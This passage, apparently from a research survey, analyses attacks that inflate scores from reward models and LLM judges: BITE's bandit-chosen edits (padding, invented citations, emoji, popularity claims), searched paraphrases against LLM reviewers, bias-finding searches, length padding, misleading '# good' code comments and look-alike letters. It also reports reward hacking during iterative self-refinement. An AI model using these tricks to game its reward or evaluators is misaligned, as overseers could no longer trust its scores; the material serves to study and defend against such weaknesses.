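The second term of the formula matters when the two kinds of rewrite vary by different amounts. If the flattering rewrites had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 16 would gain an extra 1.77 points even if flattery had no effect on the average reward. The tester should therefore report the average score of all the rewrites as well as the highest score.

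### Using the scores to choose the next edit

A language model can also learn from scores without any change to its weights if it sees the scores while it revises. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind with essays. Over repeated revisions, scores from a language-model evaluator rose while scores from human annotators fell.

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found that plain paraphrases of a paper's abstract hardly raised the marks that LLM reviewers gave the paper, but paraphrases found by a search did. On the ICLR conference's 0-to-10 scale, the average mark was 4.2 for the originals, 4.6 for plain paraphrases and between 5.2 and 6.4 after a search, depending on the paraphrasing model. During the search, that model received its earlier versions with their marks and was prompted to write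 a better one. The search used 2,048 queries per paper. The plain baseline made as many paraphrases, but Kaneko doesn't state whether the best one was kept. If it wasn't, some of the search's advantage comes from picking the best of many paraphrases rather than from learning from earlier marks.

BITE, the attack on LLM judges in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, needs far fewer queries. The attacker gets 25 rounds per question and a menu of eight edits:

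- a cheerful tone
- an invented citation
- padding
- a claim that the answer is popular
- an irrelevant aside
- Markdown formatting
- a JSON-like data structure
- emoji

BITE treats the choice of edit as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, which are nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler with a limited number of coins has to divide them between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. "Contextual" means the best choice can depend on the situation, which here is the question and the current version of the answer.

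An embedding model first turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, $x_t$. BITE then picks the edit

$$b_t=\arg\max_b\left(x_t^\top\hat\theta_b+\alpha\sqrt{x_t^\top A_b^{-1}x_t}\right).$$

The first term is the predicted rise in score from edit $b$, using weights $\hat\theta_b$ fitted to the score changes that followed the edit in earlier rounds. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_b$ records the situations in which BITE has tried the edit, so the bonus is large when BITE has seldom tried it on similar text. The constant $\alpha$ scales the bonus. Suppose padding has a predicted rise of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.1, while emoji have 0.2 and 0.5. BITE tries emoji, because their total of 0.7 is higher than padding's 0.5. If emoji don't help, their predicted rise and bonus both fall, and BITE will probably choose padding next.

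A small language model makes the chosen edit, and the judge scores the result. BITE learns from how much the edit changed the score. It also keeps the three best versions so far and starts each round from one of them at random, so edits can accumulate. For example, padding might raise an answer's score from 6 to 7, and adding a citation to the padded version might raise it to 8. At the end the attacker keeps the highest-scoring version, so BITE also benefits from picking the best of many attempts.

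The researchers tested BITE against five judges on questions from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They report a success rate above 65%, counting any rise in score as a success, and gains of 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. The success rate is hard to interpret without a control, because an attacker with 25 tries can also raise the score in most cases with neutral paraphrases. Whole-number scores make ties more common, so the 96% in the table above would be too high here.

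A breakdown by question type uses a stricter criterion. When the judge grades one answer at a time, BITE counts as successful only if it raises the score by at least one point, which it does in about 95% of cases. When the judge compares two answers, BITE has to flip the verdict in the attacker's favour, and it succeeds in 65% to 79% of cases.

### How much does the learning add?

*Turning Bias into Bugs* compares BITE with three simpler procedures. The first asks a language model once to improve an answer's fluency and clarity. The second repeats that request for 25 rounds with the same pool of best versions. The third also has 25 rounds and a pool, but picks from the eight edits at random. These are the results for AlpacaEval questions with factual answers:

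| Procedure | Mean rise when graded alone (9-point scale) | Success rate when compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One general rewrite | 1.38 | 32.7% |
| Repeated general rewrites | 1.86 | 49.5% |
| Random choice of edits | 2.73 | 64.7% |
| BITE | 2.85 | 69.5% |

A single rewrite produces almost half of BITE's rise in score, and choosing rewrites at random produces about 96% of it. Most of the rise therefore comes from trying varied rewrites and keeping the best result, and learning which ones to choose adds little. The scale's upper limit hides some of the benefit of learning, since BITE's AlpacaEval answers finish at about 8.5 out of 9 on average. In pairwise comparisons, where this limit doesn't apply, learning adds about five percentage points.

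Learning adds so little because, in the published algorithm, BITE starts afresh on each question, and 25 rounds allow only about three tries of each of the eight edits. That is little data for fitting a separate set of weights to each edit. The paper proves a bound on how far BITE can fall short of the best choices, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything over 25 rounds.

The repeated general rewrites are the closest to a control for best-of-$k$ selection, since they use the same number of tries and also keep the best. They aren't a neutral control, because asking for clarity may really improve an answer. Random edits gained 0.87 points more, which suggests that the menu adds something beyond repeated polishing, although some of the difference could come from the edits' greater variety. The menu showed no advantage on Arena-Hard's factual questions, judged in pairs, where repeated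 rewrites succeeded 69.6% of the time and random edits 69.3%.

### Differences between judges

On chatbot answers, BITE's average gain ranged from 1.35 points against Llama-3.3-70B to 2.01 against Qwen3-235B. The order changed when the judges scored material from an automated review benchmark. The score from DeepSeek-R1 rose by 1.96 points, from 5.67 to 7.63, while the scores from Qwen3-235B and o3-mini rose by only 0.49 and 0.24. A judge that is easy to influence on one task may therefore be much harder to influence on another.

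To find out what each judge rewarded, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts score changes from changes in 18 text features. Longer text and more italics were associated with higher scores from all five judges. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores to text with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave it lower scores. These associations come from texts that BITE and the other procedures had already edited, so they are weaker evidence than counterfactual pairs.

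The researchers also tested answers that had succeeded against one judge on the others. Success rates fell sharply, which *Turning Bias into Bugs* attributes to each judge having its own biases. Selection could explain part of the drop. The attacker kept those versions because one judge happened to score them highly, and a second judge would not reproduce the part of the score that was due to chance, even with the same biases.

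Kaneko's paraphrases kept more of their effect with other reviewers. The originals averaged 2.7 across five conferences' scales. Paraphrases optimised against one reviewer averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 with that reviewer and between 3.2 and 3.8 with others. The search scored each version by averaging eight reviews, which reduces random variation in the scores and may help explain why more of the effect remained.

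### Does the meaning survive?

GPT-5 rated how well each of BITE's edits preserved the meaning of an answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. Padding and the JSON-like structure scored 1.000, Markdown 0.991 and emoji 0.986. The irrelevant aside scored 0.950, the claim of popularity 0.940 and the cheerful tone 0.887. The appeal to authority scored lowest, at 0.717, which is unsurprising because it cites a book that doesn't exist.

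That edit makes an answer worse, so it belongs with the false claims rather than the changes of style. The claim of popularity is also more than a change of style, because it can include a statement that earlier evaluators rated the answer highly, which is closer to a message to the judge.

GPT-5 rated one edit at a time, but BITE's final answers can contain several. The researchers used an embedding model to compare the final answers with the originals, and the average similarity was 0.92 on AlpacaEval and 0.91 on Arena-Hard. Neither the ratings nor the similarity scores measure quality, and apart from starting with strong answers, the researchers did little to rule out the possibility that the edits really improved the answers.

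The same loop would run on a reward model, but the paper doesn't test this. Training the attacking model's weights on the target's scores takes more compute. Zhang, Huo and colleagues did this in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), with a leading reward model as the target.

### Searching for attributes instead of texts

BITE produces a high-scoring answer to one question. Wang and colleagues use evolutionary search to find attributes that raise the reward on many questions, improving the candidates through repeated selection and variation.

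The search starts with a set of prompts on one topic. Six open language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, write answers, and the reward model scores them. Another language model then receives several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that might explain the ranking. The researchers reversed the scores it received, so the highest-scoring answers appeared to score lowest, and asked the model what the low-scoring answers had in common. This made the model more likely to name undesirable features. They also didn't mention reward model biases, because the model might then have listed known ones.

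Merging duplicates leaves 64 candidate attributes. A rewriter adds each attribute $A$ to existing answers. The search estimates $R(A)$, the average rise in reward, and $J(A)$, the rate at which an independent judge prefers the version with the attribute. It measures $R(A)$ first and discards the candidates with the lowest values before calling the judge, because judge calls are the main expense.

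A good candidate attribute has a high $R(A)$ and a low $J(A)$, but these two aims can conflict. Suppose attribute X has $R = 0.9$ and $J = 0.30$, Y has $R = 0.4$ and $J = 0.05$, and Z has $R = 0.3$ and $J = 0.20$. Y beats Z on both measures, but neither X nor Y beats the other on both. X and Y are therefore on the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. The search keeps the candidates on the frontier, sets them aside, and finds the frontier of the rest, repeating this until it has kept 16.

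A language model then writes four variations of each surviving attribute, using the attribute's history and earlier results as a guide. The new attributes and their 16 parents go through the tests again on new prompts. Four rounds of variation add 256 attributes to the original 64, for a total of 320 per topic.

The search can find a bias by first exploring attributes that aren't biases. In one run, a typo in a sampled answer led to the candidate "spelling errors" and then to "repeated words", both of which lowered the reward. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it. A method that discarded every attribute with a negative $R(A)$ would have missed the extra-spaces bias.

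### What the attribute search found

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with 20 topics. The search found 17 candidates across seven topics, and the final test on unseen prompts confirmed ten of them. The candidates included ending a reply about Python with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and offering a silent version of every TikTok idea. The search found none in the other 13 topics, which included medical advice, school mathematics and workplace emails.

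The search yielded only ten biases from roughly 6,400 attributes, but its filters were strict. Strict filters were necessary because best-of-$k$ selection applies to attributes as well as to texts. If 320 attributes all had no effect and were estimated independently, the highest estimate would be about 2.9 standard errors above zero by chance. Testing the selected attributes on new prompts removes most of these false discoveries.

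A confirmed attribute may still describe too narrowly what the reward model scores highly. For questions about made-up events, one candidate attribute was a short quotation from a named official. This led the researchers to write a broader attribute by hand that covered invented details in general, and the reward model gave higher scores for that too.

The researchers checked whether the rounds of variation help by comparing their search with two others that also tested 320 attributes per topic. One had fewer rounds with more variations in each. The other, a flat search, proposed all 320 at the start and tested them once. They scored each search by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a deduction for any that resembled a stronger one. The search with the most rounds scored highest and the flat search scored lowest.

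The researchers ran each version of the search only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare, so they treat the longer search's advantage as tentative. That advantage may not come from variation alone. The longer search tests each surviving attribute on several batches of prompts before validation, while the flat search uses one batch per attribute, so the longer search has more chances to reject attributes that scored well by chance.

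In a separate recall test, the researchers planted a known bias to see whether the first step would propose it. They added a fixed amount to the reward of every answer with a certain attribute, and subtracted the same amount in the copy of the reward model that stood in for the judge. The attributes tested were opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. The language model often proposed the right attribute even when random noise nearly hid the planted effect. Its success depended more on how common the attribute was in the sampled answers than on the noise, and was highest when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it.

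This test had only ten trials per setting and covered only the proposal step. The three attributes are also familiar features of chatbot prose, so a language model might suggest them regardless of the scores. Wang and colleagues think the results under heavy noise suggest that the model wasn't relying strictly on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The test is therefore weak evidence that the search would find an unfamiliar bias, especially one for an attribute absent from all six models' sampled answers.

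## Does a longer answer score higher?

In 2023, longer answers usually scored much higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of three public preference collections. WebGPT contains long answers to open questions, with human labels. Stack contains answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations that a language model deliberately wrote to be good or bad. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight answers and correlated their lengths with their rewards. A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rises linearly with length, and 0 would mean no linear trend.

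| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's mean answer length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the policy's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favoured them strongly. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected answer in every training pair. Most gaps stayed close to zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher reward, even if the label favoured the shorter one. The researchers suspect that a few easy pairs, in which length alone predicts the label, had an outsized effect on training.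 Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often didn't always help; on RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

The last row of the table comes from training policies against these reward models. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain occurred within groups, so nearly all of it came from longer answers. The 2% figure is unreliable because training lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. A run with a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model kept answers shorter, and the figure was 15%. On Stack, answers were already near the length limit, which may be why length mattered less there.

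The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a fixed target such as 156 tokens. A simulated panel of LLM judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only policy's win rate was one point higher than that policy's. The judges may also favor longer answers, but length wasn't their only criterion. Picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy but won only 48% of the time.

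### Five reward models, old and new

Reward models have changed since then, partly because developers now choose training data with length in mind. Fein and colleagues tested five models that span the change:

- **Skywork-Llama-8B**, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote, and which Wang and colleagues searched for biases
- **Skywork-Qwen-8B**
- **Skywork-Qwen-0.6B**, a much smaller model
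- **AllenAI-Llama-8B**, from the Allen Institute for AI
- **DeBERTa**, a 2023 reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on an older kind of language model that reads text but doesn't write it

The three Skywork models, all from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, share a training recipe but differ in their base language model, so any difference in their results suggests an effect of the base model or its size. On RewardBench 2, which can require a model to score the right answer above several wrong ones, Skywork-Llama-8B scored 89.4% and DeBERTa 26.4%.

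The length test used short and padded solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and Fein and colleagues drew one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then instructed the same model to make the correct solution at least two to three times as long while keeping the final answer. The padded solutions averaged 477 words.

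| Reward model | Short correct solution beats the wrong one | Padded correct solution beats the wrong one | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

In this test, when the correct and incorrect solutions are about the same length, DeBERTa scores the correct one higher only about half the time. Padding the correct solution raises that to 84%, because DeBERTa gives longer text higher scores. The same padding makes the four newer models less accurate. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores a short wrong solution above a padded correct one about 44% of the time, compared with 19% before padding.

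These rates also give a lower bound on how often padding changed the reward. If a wrong solution beats the short solution but loses to the padded version, padding must have raised the reward. With DeBERTa, this happened on at least 34% of the problems, and the true share could be higher because ranking changes in the other direction may have offset some of these cases. By the same reasoning, padding lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's reward on at least 25% of the problems.

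The experiment didn't pad wrong solutions, which is what an attacker would do. DeBERTa would presumably give those higher scores too. The researchers checked correctness only before padding, so some padded solutions may contain new mistakes and deserve a lower reward. The instruction also asked for more explanation and context, so a pupil might prefer the longer version, and "padding" is a slightly unfair name for it.

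Fein and colleagues think the newer models overcorrect because their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. That is plausible but untested, and training on mathematics data may also lead models to score longer answers lower, even without such curation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained ordinary reward models on preferences between mathematics solutions. Among the preferred solutions in the test set, longer ones got markedly lower rewards. However, these solutions answer different problems, and hard problems need longer solutions, so the trend may reflect difficulty more than length.

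### The same model, two opposite results

Fein and colleagues also correlated reward with length across all the answers in RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B seems to score longer answers higher there, with a correlation of 0.267. The correlation is positive for all five models, including the four that gave lower scores to padded solutions.

Part of the explanation is that these correlations mix answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a capital city and another for an essay, and a reward model gives every answer to the first a 1 and every answer to the second a 6. Length doesn't affect the reward within either prompt, but the correlation across both is strongly positive because the essays are longer. The Bradley–Terry formula leaves each prompt's overall reward level arbitrary, so a correlation across prompts can come entirely from differences between these levels.

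Fein and colleagues' paper also reports how length correlates with reward among answers to the same prompt. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, calculated the correlation for each prompt, and averaged the results.

| Reward model | Across prompts, RewardBench 2 | Within a prompt, AlpacaEval | Within a problem, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
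| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

(The first column uses ranks and the other two use raw values, so small differences between them mean little.)

Most of the apparent preference for length disappears when answers to the same prompt are compared. The columns use different prompts, but the paper also makes the comparison on a single set of AlpacaEval answers, where the average size of the correlation is 0.316 with all prompts mixed and about 0.10 within a prompt. Using their double-rewriting method, RATE, Reber and colleagues also estimated a smaller effect of length than a comparison of averages suggests.

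The newer models' correlations are much smaller than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found among answers to the same prompt. Some of that drop may come from the answers tested rather than from better reward models, because DeBERTa, itself from 2023, reaches only 0.17 and 0.30 here.

Skywork-Llama-8B still shows a weak positive correlation between length and score on open-ended questions and almost none on mathematics, where it lost 7.5 points under padding. These results are compatible because when a language model writes 64 answers to one question, the longer ones also differ from the shorter ones in content. They may cover more of the question, or the short ones may have stopped too early. The correlation includes the effects of these differences, whereas padding only adds words to a finished solution.

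The GSM8K column also gives reason to doubt that the newer models are biased against length. If they simply scored long solutions lower, the correlation between length and score within a problem should be clearly negative, but for all four it is within 0.03 of zero. Ordinary solutions to a problem may not vary enough in length for such a bias to show, or the models may be reacting to something else in the padded text, such as laboured restatement. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference matters to an attacker because only a bias against length would make every long answer likely to score lower.

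### Information or just words?

The best attempt to separate useful length from empty length used an LLM judge, not a reward model. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, assume that a judge's view of an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

Desirability, $D$, covers correctness, consistency and tone, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which the researchers estimate with an entropy measure. Repeating a paragraph adds words but doesn't change $H$.

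GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. An answer repeated three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy, and long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. When GPT-4 was told to be thorough, its answers won 65.8% of the time against its ordinary answers, while deliberately concise ones won 16.0%. So this judge preferred longer answers when the extra words added information, and otherwise marked them down. The experiments support the idea that both parts matter, but not the claim that their effects are additive.

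People also preferred the detailed answers, choosing them over the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time and choosing the concise ones only 10.8% of the time. When Hu and colleagues matched each answer with a rival of similar length, these rates moved closer to 50%, to 56.0% and 29.6%. Length therefore explained much of people's preference. But people sometimes preferred a shorter answer, as when the question was whether a tweet was offensive and they chose a much shorter answer than GPT-4's choice of more than 500 words.

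Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models, including FsfairX. All ten gave the lowest reward to the concise answers and the highest to the detailed ones. The paper presents this as length bias, but people in its own human evaluation also preferred the detailed answers.

For nine of the ten models, the score gain from ordinary to detailed answers was smaller than the gain from concise to ordinary, and for the median model it was about 31% as large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the human win rates correspond to a gap of about 2.1 points between concise and ordinary answers and 0.5 between ordinary and detailed, so the second gap is 22% of the first. The comparison is rough, but the reward models seem to favor extra detail only a little more than people do. This fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models differ from people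 more on vagueness and jargon than on length.

The smaller second step could mean that reward flattens out as answers grow, but it would also appear if the detailed answers were only slightly longer than the ordinary ones. A proper test would add information to the same answer in equal amounts and score every version. The GSM8K results suggest that for some models reward eventually falls as answers grow, at least for mathematics.

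### When padding works as an attack

Padding works best on a reward model that can't judge the content. DeBERTa is at chance on short mathematics solutions, so content does little to offset the effect of length on its scores. Length bias also hurts best-of-$N$ selection. Choosing among 64 attempts at each GSM8K problem, DeBERTa picked a correct one 32.8% of the time, while the four newer models did so between 65.8% and 71.9% of the time. Length explains only part of DeBERTa's low accuracy, since removing the length signal from its internal state raised the figure to just 36.4%.

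Adding words to a mathematics solution is more likely to lower its score with the newer models. The effect on open-ended answers is less clear, because nobody in these papers padded such answers with empty text and scored them with the newer models. The correlations suggest that any gain would be small. Even the highest of the four, 0.134 for Skywork-Llama-8B, means that a linear fit on length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in reward within a typical prompt. Adding detail is more likely to raise the score than adding empty words, but if the detail is true and relevant, the answer has improved and the higher reward isn't the result of an attack.

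If a reward model penalises padding, as AllenAI-Llama-8B may do by giving a fully explained solution a lower score, a rewriter can raise the reward by cutting the explanation. When the reader needed that explanation, the cut counts as a rewriting attack, just as padding did with DeBERTa. A policy trained against such a model could learn to write curt answers. Adding a length penalty, as Lamparth and colleagues did with Skywork-Llama-8B, would make the answers even more curt on any task where the reward model already prefers short ones.

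## Do paraphrase, formatting and writing style change the score?

A paraphrase or a new layout should not change an answer's content, so a reward model that judges content would give nearly the same score before and after. Wu and colleagues tested this on ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven return a number, and three are generative reward models, which compare two answers and pick one.

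The researchers started from RewardBench's pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to one prompt. They applied 28 transformations, most of which change both answers in the same way, and counted how often each model still ranked the better answer higher. The transformations belong to three families:

- Controlled transformations follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answer.
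- Naturalistic ones imitate noise that a reward model might meet in use. They include typing errors, translation into Spanish and back, and paraphrases by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.
- Domain-targeted ones apply only to code, mathematics or requests that a chatbot should refuse.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that three of the seven reward models ranked correctly, before and after. The starting figures vary because each transformation applies to a different set of pairs. (Skywork 8B here is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which is older than the Skywork-Llama-8B of the length tests.)

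| Family | Transformation | Skywork 8B | InternLM 20B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Quotation marks around prompt and answer | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 |
| Controlled | Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 |
| Controlled | Empty phrases such as "and true is true" | 92 → 85 | 89 → 87 | 85 → 79 |
| Controlled | Prompt written in a simple cipher | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 79 → 60 |
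| Naturalistic | Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 |
| Naturalistic | Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 |
| Naturalistic | Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 |
| Domain-targeted | Python code with short names and little spacing | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 62 |
| Domain-targeted | "# bad" on each line of right code, "# good" on each line of wrong code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 |
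| Domain-targeted | Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 |

Quotation marks make almost no difference, but paraphrasing lowers these models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. A 16-point fall means that paraphrasing reversed the ranking in at least 16% of pairs, and in more if it also corrected some wrong rankings. Swapping in look-alike letters changes nothing a reader would see, but it reduces the accuracy of InternLM's model to little better than chance.

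The generative reward models were no more robust. The largest generative Skywork model fell from 92% to 82% under paraphrase and from 99% to 42% when the code contained misleading comments.

Some of the accuracy lost on paraphrased answers may be justified, because a paraphrase can blur the detail that made one answer better, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand. Meaningless text can also raise accuracy. QRM, one of the seven reward models, went from 71% to 83% when both answers ended in phrases like "and true is true".

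### From an unstable ranking to an attack

An attacker needs an edit that raises the score of the one answer they control, and they can't identify one just by knowing that the scores are unstable. Suppose a good answer scores 5 and a bad one 3, and after paraphrasing they score 2 and 2.5. The ranking has flipped, which counts against the reward model, but both answers lost points. Several of the transformations also leave the answer unchanged. The cipher, for instance, changes only the prompt.

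An attacker can exploit this instability by trying many paraphrases and keeping the one with the highest score. In an invented example, every good answer scores 2 points higher than a bad one, and paraphrasing shifts each reward at random with a standard deviation of 1.4. If both answers are paraphrased, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2, and the ranking flips in about 16% of pairs. The best of 16 independent paraphrases of the bad answer gains about 2.5 points on average, enough to overtake the good one. Real paraphrases resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller.

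The mathematics result is more useful to an attacker. In RewardBench, right solutions mark the answer with a LaTeX box and wrong ones use an "# Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell from 95% to 73% for Skywork 8B, the largest fall among the seven reward models. Raw rewards fell for right solutions that lost the box and rose for wrong solutions that gained it, so a rewriter could probably raise the score of a wrong solution by boxing its final number. This wouldn't work on every reward model, since InternLM's accuracy didn't fall, and even Skywork 8B still ranked the right solution higher in nearly three quarters of the pairs.

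Skywork 8B's accuracy stayed at 93% when the researchers added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs. It collapsed only when the incorrect program was labeled "# good" and the correct one "# bad", so the contrast between the labels seems to be responsible. An attacker can label only their own code, and the benchmark has no test with "# good" on one program and no label on the other, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit this effect.

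### Bold type, lists and extra spaces

Wang and colleagues tested seven familiar formatting features, including bold type, lists and emoji, before searching Skywork-Llama-8B for unknown biases. They measured the direction of each effect by editing one answer at a time, and instructed their three rewriters not to change the facts or other formatting.

On 512 prompts from a broad mix of training datasets, the reward model favoured only bold type. On 64 prompts asking how to do everyday tasks, it also favoured lists. It did not favour emoji, which BITE tries on LLM judges, on either set.

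The preference for lists may be good judgement, because numbered steps for a task like descaling a kettle are easier to follow. The formatting test gives only rewards, so we can't tell from it whether the answers deserved them. A reward for bold type looks more suspicious, since anyone can add bold to almost any answer without changing a word. An average over many topics can also hide an effect. A tester who used only the broad prompts would have concluded that lists don't matter to this reward model, even though an attacker could use them to raise the scores of how-to guides.

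The strangest finding came from the later search, on questions asking for the assistant's opinion about politics. It was the bias towards extra spaces, which the search had reached by way of a typo. Each attribute in the table is a variation on the one before:

| Step | Attribute | Mean change in reward | Judge's preference for the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
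| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The judge nearly always rejected the triple-spaced version. Wang and colleagues took each row's figures from a different small batch of prompts, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 doesn't show that triple spaces work less well than extra spacing in general. They then tried triple spaces on all 20 of their topics, and the bias appeared in most of those where users wanted a conversational reply in plain text.

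A gain of 0.41 is small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it raises an even chance of winning to 60%. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 ranged from under 4 points to about 20 across the three Skywork V2 reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, so triple spaces would decide only close contests. A policy is also unlikely to learn to use them. If the starting model triple-spaces one answer in a million, and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies those odds by $e^{4.1}$, to only about 60 in a million. Wang and colleagues likewise note that some of their biases may lie too far from a policy's normal text for training to find them.

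The ranking test in reWordBench would miss a bias like this one. If the tester puts triple spaces into both answers and both gain 0.41, the ranking doesn't change and the reward model looks robust. But an attacker who edits only one answer gains 0.41 over the other. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the raw rewards a lot while hardly changing the rankings.

### Five exaggerated features, with people as the check

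Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write an answer to each question, rewrite it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrite the result to tone that feature down again. As in RATE, they compared the two rewrites with each other. They asked both people and models to judge them.

Each of the five features had 100 pairs. For length, structure and jargon, the questions were single sentences that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology. Three people voted on each pair. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same Skywork preference collection.

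| Exaggerated feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Pairs on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |

(The figure for length follows from the other rows and the paper's overall average of 39.4%.)

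The last column is needed because two graders can choose a feature equally often and still disagree about which answers it suits. For example, the reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often overall as people did, but disagreed with people on two pairs in five.

Adding structure nearly always raised the reward, and people usually liked the result, so most of those edits were improvements. The reward rose far more often than Wang and colleagues' result for lists on broad prompts would suggest. However, the two papers used different reward models and questions, and one counted how often the reward rose while the other averaged the size of the change. In the appendix of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. The error is probably only in the printed text, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure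 pairs didn't test what they were meant to.

The reward models had no overall preference for jargon, choosing it in 47.5% of pairs, so a rewriter who added technical terms blindly would gain nothing on average. But an attacker can see the scores and discard the edits that fail. The reward models chose jargon about 27 percentage points more often than people did, and the two disagreed on more than 50% of pairs. The reward models must therefore have chosen jargon against people's judgement in at least 38% of all pairs. That is about four in five of the pairs where they chose jargon, compared with at most 58% for length. An attacker who keeps only the edits that score higher would thus make answers worse more reliably by adding jargon than by adding length.

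However, the plain version had been rewritten for non-experts, so it may have been clearer than the answer an attacker would start from. The exaggerated version was written for "a technically proficient audience", but most of the voters presumably were not technically proficient.

The vagueness result is large, but there are two reasons to be cautious about it. First, the researchers voted on those pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge, and they had already defined vagueness as a flaw. Second, in the example they print, the vague answer is broken into labelled points ("Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications"), while the specific answer is continuous prose. Reward models that choose structured text nine times in ten might favour such an answer for its layout.

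The human votes on length are weak evidence about any single pair. The paper reports 71.9% agreement, but a two-to-one vote counts as 67%, so only about 16% of the pairs with a majority were unanimous. Three people guessing between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, or less often if some called a tie. The overall preference for the shorter version is more reliable because it is based on 89 pairs and is far from an even split.

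On the same pairs, three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) erred differently from the reward models. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

### Writing that resembles a particular model's

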